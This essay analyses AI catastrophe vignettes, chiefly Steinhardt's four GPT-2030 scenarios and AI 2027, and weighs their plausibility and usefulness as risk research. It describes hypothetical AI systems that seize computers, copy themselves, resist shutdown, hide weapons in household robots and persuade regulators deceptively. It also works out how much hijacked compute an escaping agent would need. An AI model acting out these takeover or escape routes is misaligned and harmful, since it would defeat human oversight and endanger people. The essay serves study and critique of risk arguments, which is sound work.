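# Scenario Narratives of AI Catastrophe: What Short Stories About AI Drives Can and Cannot Show About Long-Run Risk

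## What a risk vignette is and what it is used to argue

A risk vignette is a short, concrete story that describes, step by step, how an artificial intelligence system could cause a catastrophe. The story is usually tied to a date or a generation of models. Some researchers use such stories, alongside more abstract reasoning, to argue that AI poses a long-run risk to humanity.

In one vignette, a user asks a language model to collect all the information it can find about physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Its habit of gathering information comes to override its safety training. It hacks into other people's computers and runs thousands of copies of itself there, because more computing power lets it gather information faster. It then disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to keep humans from shutting it down.

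The story comes from *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), a blog post in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tells four such stories. He says each is unlikely to come true as written because it is so specific. What a story like this proves depends on what its author uses it for. Showing that disaster could arrive by some route takes much less support than showing when it will arrive, and a story can change a politician's mind without being accurate.

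### The terms

Steinhardt defines a *drive* as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. Hunger is a drive in people, though a person can resist it and fast. Helpfulness is a drive in a chatbot, and the chatbot's tendency to avoid harm opposes it. A drive need not involve a goal. Steinhardt's example is a bull in a china shop, which has a large effect on its surroundings without aiming at anything. But a drive must persist, so a chatbot that makes up a fact has merely behaved badly, while one that also insists on the made-up fact and works to convince a doubtful user has a drive.

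An *unwanted drive* is one that nobody built in on purpose and that leads to undesired results. It can come from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated goal while defeating its purpose. A pupil who memorises the answer key does this, as did a neural network meant to optimise traffic speed on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic as a whole worse. An unwanted drive can also arise when nothing is wrong with the score. An *emergent drive* comes from a sub-skill that a system learned in training and then applies where nobody meant it to. Well-fed house cats still hunt birds, for example, because cats evolved to hunt to survive. The drive in the physics story is emergent. The developers had taught the model to look things up when a request called for it, and the model came to do so even when the request didn't.

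The weeks-long run also matters because it gives the agent time for *goal drift*, a gradual departure from its assigned goal. For example, a committee set up to plan a party might, a year later, spend most of its time on its own budget. In the physics story, the agent drifts because a language model generates each new piece of text from the text before it. The longer it gathers information, the more information gathering its record contains for it to continue.

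The story relies on *instrumental convergence* to explain how an AI goes from looking things up to breaking into computers. This is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as gaining resources and surviving. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a football club would both benefit from getting money first. For an AI system, *resource acquisition* means gaining computing power, money, access or equipment beyond what it was given for the task. An agent that rents a second server on its owner's credit card without asking has acquired resources in this sense, while one that only uses the server its owner rented has not.

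*Misalignment* is harm caused by a system pursuing something its developers did not intend. The physics story is an example, since the user was only curious. *Misuse* is harm caused by people using a system for bad ends, such as a terrorist group getting a model to help it design a virus. The two can occur together, as when a government trains a model to spread through an enemy's computers and some copies then spread everywhere else.

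The last distinction, and the one readers of AI news most often miss, is between *capability*, which is what a model can do, and *propensity*, which is how often it does it unprompted. Most adults could shoplift, but few do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a long scenario that gives dates for events at a fictional AI company, builds this distinction into its plot. The company's safety team finds that its new model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it somehow escaped. The scenario notes that these tests show only an ability, and leave open whether the model "would 'want' to do this". The physics story requires both capability and propensity, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model that could not hack would stay where it is, and so would one that could hack well but had no tendency to grab machines.

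### Where the stories come from

The worry is older than language models. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". His running example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is already a small vignette, though an undated one, about a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and it has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would also benefit from money for chess books and chess tutors.

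Omohundro and Steinhardt use the word "drives" in slightly different ways. Omohundro reasons from the idea of a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and he says outright that he doesn't care how engineers built it. Steinhardt's drives are patterns that training happens to produce, so finding out which ones a model has requires examining it. The physics story uses one of each, and it can fail at either step. It starts with a learned habit of gathering information, then applies Omohundro's inference that a system seeking more of something will also seek the resources to get it.

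In June 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Katja Grace organised a two-day online workshop for writing such stories. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts and revise their own. Kokotajlo's own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), appeared that August. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that writers of ordinary stories begin with an ending and arrange everything else to reach it.

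Steinhardt brought the drives and the dated stories together in three linked posts in 2023. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023) extrapolated past rates of progress to a hypothetical 2030 model. The forecast included superhuman coding and hacking, work at about five times human speed, and enough hardware at the developer for 1.8 million years of human-speed work (range 400,000 to 10 million). A companion post set out the idea of unwanted drives. The four vignettes followed on 10 November. Their protagonist is *GPT2030++*, the forecast model plus human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling (roughly, the ability to predict how the world will respond).

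The plus signs in GPT2030++ mark a substantial step up from the model Steinhardt forecast in June. He guessed, very roughly, that the 2030 model would run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside steering, while the physics model runs unattended for weeks. By November his median date for a system at least as capable as GPT2030++ was 2035, so the "2030" in the title is mostly a label.

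*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, with numerical forecasts alongside a story with two alternative endings. Its successor, *AI 2040* (2026), looks similar, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues say it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Four uses

**Showing that an outcome is possible.** A *possibility claim* is a claim that an outcome could come about in some coherent way, and a *probability claim* gives its likelihood. The two are easy to confuse when reading Steinhardt's estimates. For each of his four scenarios, he puts the probability that something like it is *possible* at between 3% and 20%. For the scenario to happen, he notes, a system at the level of GPT2030++ would also have to attempt it and succeed. His estimates therefore don't mean that there is up to a 20% chance of a physics chatbot attacking the power grid.

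One working route is enough to establish a possibility claim, but every step of that route has to hold. Theory can test the inferences, such as whether a drive to gather facts really leads to trying to seize hardware. Experiments can test whether real models take single steps of the story under controlled conditions, and incidents show which steps deployed systems have already taken. If a step is impossible, the story fails as told, but the outcome might still happen by another route. That makes possibility claims hard to refute. It also means that little should rest on one alone, since many terrible outcomes are possible.

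*AI Vignettes Project* (2021), from AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast the future of AI, lists as its first purpose checking that abstract views "have plausible concrete instantiations". For example, someone may believe in a general way that companies will slow down in time to avoid a catastrophe, then try to write out how and find that the story depends on a very unlikely event.

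Something close to this happened to the *AI 2027* team. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Daniel Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team wanted a happy ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months was too short to make the AI safe. They tried for a while but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic, because the necessary geopolitics kept looking implausible. Their difficulty is informative, but it partly reflects their own views, and a team with other views of Washington and Beijing might have managed it. The test of this use is therefore whether people who know computer security, biology or arms control find the steps credible, and whether the author's estimate changes when they don't. AI Impacts revises each draft until complaints about realism subside, so the result depends on how good the critics are.

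*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Adding detail to a forecast can lower its probability but never raise it. This follows from the *conjunction rule*, under which several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Rain tomorrow, for example, is at least as likely as rain tomorrow and a late bus.

Lifland accepts this, and recalls the team giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific set of final goals the scenario assigns its AIs. He told Filan that the team meant the larger outline as a forecast, including the approximate date, the misalignment and the involvement of governments. They had to choose some details to tell the story, and almost any they chose would have been unlikely.

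Lifland explains that a scenario built from the most probable event at each point can leave out strange events even when at least one will probably occur. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. In any single month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, so a story that follows the most likely path contains no strange events. But over thirty months, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thinks his team probably erred in this direction by including too few shocks.

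One way round the problem is to write several stories. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two possible paths each. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. Ten endings cover more possible futures than two, but they are also much harder to prove wrong.

We can test a forecast by comparing it with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own predictions, but they made them in public, so anyone can grade them again. This method works only for the parts of the story whose dates have passed. For the catastrophe at the end, the available test is to estimate how probable each step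 is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiply those probabilities to get the probability of the whole chain.

**Persuading.** *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It was also meant to reach a wide audience. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it and it worried him, according to the Croatian news site tportal, in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called it a work of fiction, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

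Neither reaction is good evidence of how the story affects readers. Vance may have been worried already, and Marcus may have been unpersuadable. To measure the effect, researchers have to give the story to some people and an argument, or nothing, to others, and then compare their opinions. Even a large effect would not be evidence that the story is true. If anything, a persuasive story warrants suspicion, because the details that make a scenario feel real also make that exact scenario improbable.

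## The four GPT-2030 vignettes, step by step

Steinhardt tells four stories about the same hypothetical model, including the one about the physics agent. In the other three, competition between companies produces a ruthless business AI, a government's cyberattack spreads far beyond its target, and terrorists use a stolen model to design a virus. He uses the stories to argue that a catastrophe is plausible. By catastrophe he means human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the permanent loss of infrastructure that society depends on.

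### What GPT2030++ can do

Each story assumes that the world already has a system at least as capable as GPT2030++. Steinhardt gives it seven capabilities:

1. superhuman programming and hacking
2. superhuman persuasion
3. superhuman skill at the conceptual side of protein design, meaning that it comes up with good hypotheses and helps to plan experiments but doesn't carry them out
4. the ability to copy itself, if it has computers to run the copies on
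5. the ability to pass what one copy learns to all the others
6. thinking five times as fast as a human
7. human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling

The first six come from the June forecast and were roughly Steinhardt's median estimates for 2030. He defends adding the seventh on the grounds that it requires "merely" human-level performance. This defence is weak, because a system can be superhuman at chess and still be unable to plan a holiday. Planning also matters a great deal in the stories. In one, an AI hides its intentions until its robots are in most homes. His median date for all seven together was 2035.

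*What will GPT-2030 look like?* gives the reasoning behind several items on the list. Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words a minute. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and GPT-3.5 about 1,200. His 2030 figure of five times human speed was a guess, and he would not have been surprised by anything from half to twenty times. He based the persuasion item on how much practice a model could get. A model that talks with a million people at once gets a million hours of conversation in an hour, or 114 years, which is far more than any con artist has had. Because identical copies can share what they learn, a million of them could gain about 2,500 years of experience in a day.

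Nothing on the list involves physical skills. In June, Steinhardt expected these to develop more slowly than digital skills, because data from the physical world costs more to collect and evolution has already made people good at physical tasks. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own. Even so, two of the four stories involve an AI controlling fleets of machines.

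### Scenario 1: information gathering

1. The developers train the model to look for outside information when a task calls for it. For safety, they train it to do so only when a user asks or the request implies it. The model acquires a drive to gather new information, which the right request can set off.
2. A user asks for everything the model can find about physics. It stops after five or ten facts. The user keeps trying, eventually gets it to continue in a loop, and leaves it running for several weeks.
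3. In the loop, the drive becomes stronger than the safety training.
4. To gather information faster, the model breaks into machines with graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that run large AI models, and runs thousands of copies of itself there. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers to get more information.
5. To avoid being shut down, it disrupts critical infrastructure.
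6. It watches people through the cameras, reacts to their plans faster than they can form them, and uses mass persuasion to win human allies. If it can also control physical machines, it takes over drones and uses them to kill political leaders.

The AI turns to gathering resources at step 4, and the whole story takes weeks. Steinhardt leaves the ending open, stopping just before the kind of outcome he set out to show was plausible. The AI gains more computers and machines every day it survives, but humanity "is pretty resilient", and he concludes only that a human victory doesn't feel like a safe bet.

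He also made the plot harder for the AI than it had to be. The model is already on the developer's own computers, which by his June estimates could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed. But central servers have many safeguards, and he thought the model would struggle to take them over unnoticed, so he sent it to less protected machines, where it could run thousands of copies instead of millions.

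### Scenario 2: business competition

1. AI systems earn a lot of money for their owners. Many firms train them, and firms start to hand over business decisions too, because the systems can take in more data than people can.
2. The developers train the systems to obey the law and avoid harm, and regulators punish firms that don't comply. But competition pushes every firm towards the edge of the rules. Owners make their systems as "cutthroat" as they can without causing obvious problems.
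3. The systems acquire drives to earn money and to weaken competitors, because their operators want those skills and train for them. They also acquire drives to find ways around rules and to convince people that they are good, which helps them avoid regulation and get their decisions approved.
4. They test their messages on millions of users at once and become very persuasive. They convince their owners and the public that many ruthless actions serve the greater good, which makes real problems harder to spot.
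5. One company goes too far, and its AI forms a plan to eliminate all competitors. It sets up businesses in robotics, miniaturisation, chemical engineering and manufacturing. Robots become far cheaper, and most homes get one.
6. The AI has built a hidden means of control and a hidden weapon into the robots. Inspectors miss the weapon because it relies on chemistry that the AI understands better than they do. The AI waits until the robots are everywhere.
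7. It then takes control of hundreds of millions of robots, which outnumber the American and Chinese militaries by more than ten to one. It eliminates the competing firms, treats anyone who resists as another competitor, and takes most of the world's resources in order to earn more money.

The AI starts to build up resources at step 5, and each purchase has an ordinary business reason. Steinhardt has the story unfold over months to years. He had outlined its main idea in a companion post, *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (October 2023), where a model built to maximise a company's profit might sabotage competitors, lobby for favourable laws or take resources by force. He argued that telling such a model to follow the law would not solve the problem, because the model would constantly look for ways around it.

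The hidden weapon is much harder to believe than the early steps, which resemble how companies already behave. Steinhardt defends it by noting that whoever designs a backdoor has far more freedom than whoever has to find it, and he cites a backdoor in a large web company's servers that stayed out of public view for years. But people outside a company can't inspect its servers, while anyone can buy a household robot and take it apart. With hundreds of millions of robots in people's homes, the plan fails if one engineer finds the weapon and others believe her.

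### Scenario 3: a cyberattack that spreads

1. A government uses an AI system to attack a large but clearly defined target. Steinhardt's model for this is North Korea's attack on a film studio in 2014.
2. The system runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into, so that it can search for more targets. Because those computers vary in power, the government trains it to make *distilled* versions of itself, which are smaller models that imitate a larger one.
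3. This training gives the system drives to acquire computing power and to copy itself.
4. The government has built in limits that keep the attack on its target. Distillation damages those limits, and some copies end up with the goal of copying themselves anywhere they can.
5. These copies spread faster than the obedient ones and become the dominant strain. They infect a large share of the world's computers and smartphones and bring down its digital infrastructure.
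6. The system keeps inventing new ways in. People build new devices and fix every known weakness, but it takes over those devices as well. Humanity permanently loses the use of all digital devices.

In this story the AI's makers trained it to seek resources from the start. That removes the most speculative part of scenario 1, where a habit of looking things up has to grow into a habit of seizing computers. Steinhardt gives no time scale for the spread.

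Step 5 requires only natural selection, not planning by the AI. Suppose that one copy in a thousand loses its limits, and that obedient copies double every day while damaged ones triple. The ratio of damaged to obedient copies grows by half each day, so the two groups are equal in number after about 17 days. These growth rates are invented, but with any lasting advantage in spreading, the damaged copies would eventually catch up.

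The word "permanently" is more doubtful. The virus runs on the machines it is disabling, and those machines need electricity and working networks. If it brings down the world's digital infrastructure, it may cut off its own supply of both. People could also keep new devices offline while they rebuild. For Steinhardt's ending to happen, the virus has to do enough damage to stop society from recovering while leaving enough infrastructure to keep itself running.

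### Scenario 4: an engineered virus

1. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already understands some aspects of proteins better than any person. Steinhardt imagines a successor, "AlphaFold 5", that also understands language and can draw on the biological literature.
2. A terrorist group steals a copy and recruits a few people with doctorates in biology.
3. The group sets out to make a virus deadlier than any that occurs naturally. The work goes slowly, because the group is small, has to stay hidden and must avoid infecting anyone too early. Published procedures also don't always work in a new laboratory. The model speeds things up by helping the researchers past problems.
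4. After two years the group has the virus and threatens to release it.
5. If the group did release it, the virus could kill a significant share of humanity. Steinhardt adds that the sudden death of even 20% of people could destabilise society and set off further damage that would be hard to recover from.

This vignette is the exception in a post about catastrophic drives, because the model has no unwanted drive. It does what its users ask, and the people seek resources by stealing it. The story also needs few of GPT2030++'s abilities. It would work equally well with a system that was excellent at biology but useless at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

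### What 3% to 20% means

Steinhardt's estimate of 3% to 20% for each scenario is the chance that it is possible, not that it happens. The estimate takes it for granted that GPT2030++ exists. It covers "something like" each scenario, and he explains that he would want to assess the general category of risk instead of the exact sequence of events. A runaway agent that collected chemistry papers instead of physics facts would presumably count. The chance that the event really happens is then:

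P(happens) = P(possible) × P(a capable system tries, if it is possible) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that something like scenario 1 is possible. Suppose also, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that some system tries it and a 50% chance that the attempt works. Then the chance that it happens is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 3%. If the chance that it is possible is 3% instead of 20%, the chance that it happens is 0.45%.

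Steinhardt's range of 3% to 20% means he thought it 80% to 97% likely that nothing like a given scenario could work, even in a world with GPT2030++. That is much more sceptical than the stories feel. He gives one range for all four scenarios, so we can't tell which he thought more likely to be possible. The chance that anyone tries also differs a lot between them. Governments already carry out cyberattacks, so if scenario 3 is possible, somebody will probably take the first step, whereas scenario 1 requires the model to start seizing computers without anyone wanting it to.

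### Could the physics agent get enough computers?

In scenario 1, the agent needs to run thousands of copies of itself on other people's machines. Steinhardt tests this part of the scenario in an appendix by calculating how much computing power it would take.

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Steinhardt estimates that GPT-4 performs about 10¹² arithmetic operations per token. He allows GPT2030++ up to 10¹⁴, which corresponds to a model 100 times larger. He means this as a generous upper limit, and his median estimate for 2030 was about a sixth of that, 1.6 × 10¹³. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard rule for how model size should grow with training, a model 100 times larger takes 10,000 times as much computing power to train. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so at constant chip prices the larger model would cost a trillion dollars.

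He then takes human thought to run at about 4 tokens a second, which gives:

- One copy at human speed needs 10¹⁴ × 4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- Computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second can run 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 copies.
- In one week, 2,500 copies do 2,500 weeks of work, which is about 48 years. This is the source of the story's claim that the agent gets 50 years of thinking done in a week.

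The model's fivefold speed doesn't add to this total, because a copy that thinks five times as fast also uses five times as much computing power. The human rate is also uncertain. In June, Steinhardt had used 500 tokens a minute, or about 8 a second, and at that rate the same computers could run only about 1,200 copies. But his figure for operations per token is high enough to offset the difference.

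A bigger assumption, which Steinhardt notes, is that the copies can divide up the work and look for different weaknesses in parallel. If the job is to search for weaknesses in thousands of different programs, 2,500 copies can do decades of work in a week. But if each step depends on the one before it, as in a long proof, extra copies help much less.

One reader asked why he stopped at five times human speed, when he had written in a June post that models could go much faster. One reply in the comments was that extra speed means fewer copies. Under the rule in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, k³ copies can become one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 2, eight copies become one that runs four times as fast, which halves the total work. A developer with millions of copies might accept that, but an agent with only a couple of thousand probably would not.

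The agent needs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Steinhardt assumes that the largest data centres are too well protected, though he doesn't rule them out, so he looks at smaller ones. In 2023 one specialised cloud company had at least 3,500 of the leading AI chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so control of 30% of them would have been enough. In a future data centre about thirty times as large, 1% would be enough.

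Home computers are a much less promising route. Hackers have built *botnets*, or networks of hijacked machines, with more than ten million computers. At a tenth of each machine's power, ten million ordinary computers would supply only about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Steinhardt expected home devices to have much better chips by 2030. If 30% of ten million machines could each perform 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, the total would be 9 × 10¹⁹, which is his largest estimate. That total assumes the botnet uses those chips at full power. At the tenth assumed for ordinary computers, it falls to 9 × 10¹⁸.

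Even that would be plenty if scattered machines worked as well as a data centre. But most home computers are too small to hold a copy of the model, so groups of them would have to share one and constantly exchange data. The systems engineers Steinhardt consulted thought this would make them about 1,000 times less efficient than specialised hardware. That raises the requirement from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, about eleven times his largest estimate. He put the world's total computing power in 2023 at around 10²², so the botnet would have needed a tenth of it, although he expected the total to grow a lot.

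He suggests some ways to close the gap. The agent might build a botnet ten times larger than his largest estimate. It might run smaller, distilled copies of itself, though it would have to train them first. Or better software might let models run on less computing power.

None of these clearly solves another problem that one of the engineers raised, which is that each token might take a second or more. If a person thinks at 4 tokens a second, such a copy would think at a quarter of human speed or less. It could still get a lot done in parallel, but it could hardly react to people's plans faster than they form them. Both Steinhardt and the engineers found the data-centre route more plausible, and given these numbers, the story depends on it.

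### What the other experts said

Steinhardt also asked a computer security researcher about scenarios 1 and 3. The researcher was very unsure how large a botnet could get. The Slammer computer worm infected a large number of machines very quickly, but security has generally improved since then. Infecting a large share of the world's computers might now be fundamentally impossible, or a strong enough attack might still do it.

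This uncertainty matters more for scenario 3. The physics agent can do its damage with a few thousand copies in badly protected data centres, but the cyberattack has to reach a large share of the world's computers and phones and then keep taking over new ones indefinitely.

Two biology experts who looked at scenario 4 thought it might be possible, but leaned towards the view that the exact story was probably infeasible. Drug designers usually have to test on people and adjust, sometimes many times, and a group working in secret can't do that. Without such tests, even a very good conceptual understanding of biology might not be enough.

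Steinhardt had already rejected a simpler version of the story, in which an AI designs a weapon just by thinking. As he understood it, laboratories that can design new organisms took many years to build up, and they depend on practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down. He also thought the group might infect itself by accident.

But the biologists told Steinhardt that other routes to a dangerous virus were more feasible, and that these could kill 1% to 10% of the world's population. He left out the details to avoid giving anyone ideas. Deaths on that scale would still be terrible, but they have precedents. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (December 2023), he counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which works out to about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Events that killed 10% were about ten times rarer.

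When he checked the details, hacking and biological weapons turned out to be harder than he had expected. This "moderately lowered" his overall probability of catastrophe, though he doesn't give the figures before and after. The lower estimate counts in favour of the exercise, since an author who only wanted to frighten people would have had no reason to report it.

### Readers' objections to scenario 1

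On scenario 1, the experts mostly asked whether the agent could get enough computers, while readers who commented on the post asked why it would try to get them.

One of them wondered why a single user's session would matter. If one curious person can set off a runaway agent, then in a system with a hundred million users, perhaps ten thousand people are setting one off at the same time. This weakens the story as told, because some of those sessions would probably fail clumsily before any succeeded, giving the developer a chance to notice. It weakens the underlying worry less, because only one session has to succeed.

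The same reader doubted that one user could change the model's behaviour at all, since the effect should average out over everyone else's conversations. One session would indeed barely affect the model's *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that all users share. In the story, though, the change happens in the record of a single session, which the model uses as input as it continues. A pattern of behaviour may therefore persist in that session without spreading to other users' conversations.

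That answer makes it harder to explain how the copies get the drive. The copies that the agent starts on hacked machines have the ordinary weights, so if they begin with empty records, they should behave like the original, well-behaved model. To pass on the drive, the agent has to give the copies its own record or retrain them. GPT2030++ could probably do either, but Steinhardt doesn't include this step.

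Another reader saw a tension between the model repeating itself and inventing new behaviour. The drive takes over because the model continues the pattern in its past output. After thousands of searches for physics facts, the obvious continuation is another search, and breaking into a data centre would depart from that pattern. The reader thought the story would need either a different kind of reasoning or a gradual change from the old behaviour to the new.

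On such a path, the agent might start with free databases, then write a program to search them faster, then rent a server to run the program, then use a server it hadn't paid for. Each step looks a little like the last. Steinhardt doesn't describe a path like this and goes straight from the loop to the hacking. This is probably the weakest point in the story. Experiments could test whether real models behave this way in long loops.

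A third reader found it implausible that any single agent could become a global threat. Even a brilliant person working alone can't get far ahead of everyone else. The agent would have to collect data from the world to test its ideas, and the more it collected, the easier it would be to notice. Running copies of itself could increase that risk, because the original would have to stop them from acting independently and attracting attention. The reader thought it more likely that people would willingly hand economic power to many AI agents over several years, and that the agents would use it to gain political power.

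### Steinhardt's ranking

That alternative is close to scenario 2. Steinhardt himself found scenarios 2 and 3 the most plausible, followed by scenario 1 and then scenario 4.

Steinhardt noticed that the two top-ranked scenarios both combine misuse with misalignment. In scenario 2, owners knowingly make their systems ruthless, and in scenario 3 a government builds a weapon. He took this as support for the claim in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* that misuse makes misalignment worse. An attacker trains a model towards more aggressive goals than a chatbot company does, and is probably less careful about it. Steinhardt thought careful developers could likely deal with unwanted drives with enough effort, so he expected more of the danger to come from careless ones. But since scenario 1 involves only misalignment and scenario 4 only misuse, he concluded that solving only one of the two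 problems would probably not be enough.

Scenario 3's ranking above scenario 1 is a little surprising, given what the security researcher said about infecting a large share of the world's computers. Steinhardt doesn't explain the ranking in detail, but scenario 3 does have some advantages. The attackers train the model to spread, which explains where its drive comes from. They also train it to make small versions of itself that fit on ordinary machines, which avoids much of the physics agent's thousandfold loss.

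Scenario 2 is harder to assess because Steinhardt reports no expert opinion on it. He consulted biologists about scenario 4 and computer specialists about scenarios 1 and 3, and they found serious difficulties. Scenario 2 depends on robots becoming many times cheaper and on a chemical weapon staying hidden in hundreds of millions of homes. A roboticist and a chemist might well have found just as much wrong with it.

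## Why authors write concrete stories, and the case against them

The simplest argument for writing concrete stories is that specialists can check them. Steinhardt wrote his out, specialists checked them, and he learned from them that hacking and biological weapons were harder than he had expected. A biologist can correct a story in which a small group makes a virus in two years, but has nothing to correct in a general belief that AI could kill many people. But some people think the case for catastrophic risk is complete without a story, and others think the stories mislead.

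### Stories as a check on their authors

AI Impacts hoped to use vignettes to test abstract views, improve people's intuitions, notice recurring themes, fill in the range of possible futures to reduce bias, and build a collection for others to use. Its method depends on critics, and Kokotajlo gave examples of useful criticism in his invitation to the 2021 workshop. A reader might ask whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations promised each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

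This kind of criticism improves each story but not the selection of stories. AI Impacts had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set. If most of the writers already worry about an AI takeover, the collection may end up with twenty realistic takeover stories and two about an uneventful decade. We couldn't use that ratio to estimate how likely either future is, because it would reflect the writers' concerns.

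A 2024 workshop tried to connect stories to forecasts. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Groups of three then imagined that someone's scenario had come true up to a given stage, and asked when they would then expect superintelligence and how likely they would think it that humans would lose power. If a reader expects superintelligence in 2045 but would change this to 2032 if stage two happened, stage two is worth watching for. If her forecast wouldn't change, stage two may make the story more vivid, but she would learn little about the future from seeing it happen.

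Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. One organiser later helped run a version that dropped the probability questions about each scenario, and he thought this improved the workshop. That version also had people forecast scores on seven AI tests, but in hindsight he would have used about three or allowed much more time. This feedback shows that participants found the exercise helpful, but not that they became better forecasters.

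Kokotajlo has better evidence that writing a scenario produces new ideas. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he describes war games that his team played while writing *AI 2027*. In one, somebody suggested using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were cheating on a treaty, which might make a treaty possible. But the president in the game also tested his own officials for loyalty. Many failed, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought about any of this before. Having the idea doesn't show that such lie detectors are possible, however.

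His organisation, the AI Futures Project, recommends the same exercise for policies in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which challenges people to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better. In the team's own attempt, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then noticed that neither side could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. They added a crash programme to the scenario to develop it, and this changed the policies they recommended. They compare a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should ask to see but which doesn't by itself justify awarding the contract.

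The AI Futures Project also admits that scenarios have drawbacks. It is awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell a confident claim from a guess. Writers can also mislead themselves. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it (the simulation heuristic), and someone who has spent months on one future can imagine it very easily. Writing many different futures could reduce this problem, but when Kokotajlo's team held a contest for new scenarios, they received about fifteen, and he thought most were poor.

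Kokotajlo treats the stories as advocacy as well as inquiry. He told Sun that he would feel silly warning everyone about a cliff ahead while asking them not to mention it in case the bus driver sped up. He worries that AI companies will quote *AI 2027* to investors or use it to excuse cutting corners on safety, though he thinks they would find another excuse without it. He is probably right, but this also suggests that a story would have to slow the companies down through the public rather than directly.

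### The chess analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, gives a reason to think that no story is needed. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. An amateur trying to predict the next move can only guess the one that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for either player. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

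We might be confident that a much more capable AI would defeat humanity without being able to say how, just as we can expect a stronger chess player to win without knowing which moves they will play. Finding a flaw in one takeover story would then be like finding a defence to one chess opening, since the stronger player would choose another.

Predictions of this kind can be very precise in chess. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is lower by d points has an expected score of:

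1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the top player, at 2853. The gap is 1,753 points, so he can estimate his chance of winning at about 1 in 24,000 without predicting any moves.

However, chess ratings are based on many recorded games, and no AI has a record of fighting humanity. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. If Carlsen had to start without his queen and rooks, a good club player would probably beat him. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switches.

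*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a later chess parable, makes fun of a player who insists that his opponent has merely played more games, then declines to bet on himself. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that large differences in ability exist, but the better critics accept that they do.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at hacking, programming and much of science, but they argue that people will have AI tools too. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with a firm that AI runs entirely. The second firm has an advantage only if superhuman long-term strategy is worth a lot. They doubt that it is, because the world is chaotic and, beyond a certain point, even a brilliant planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb.

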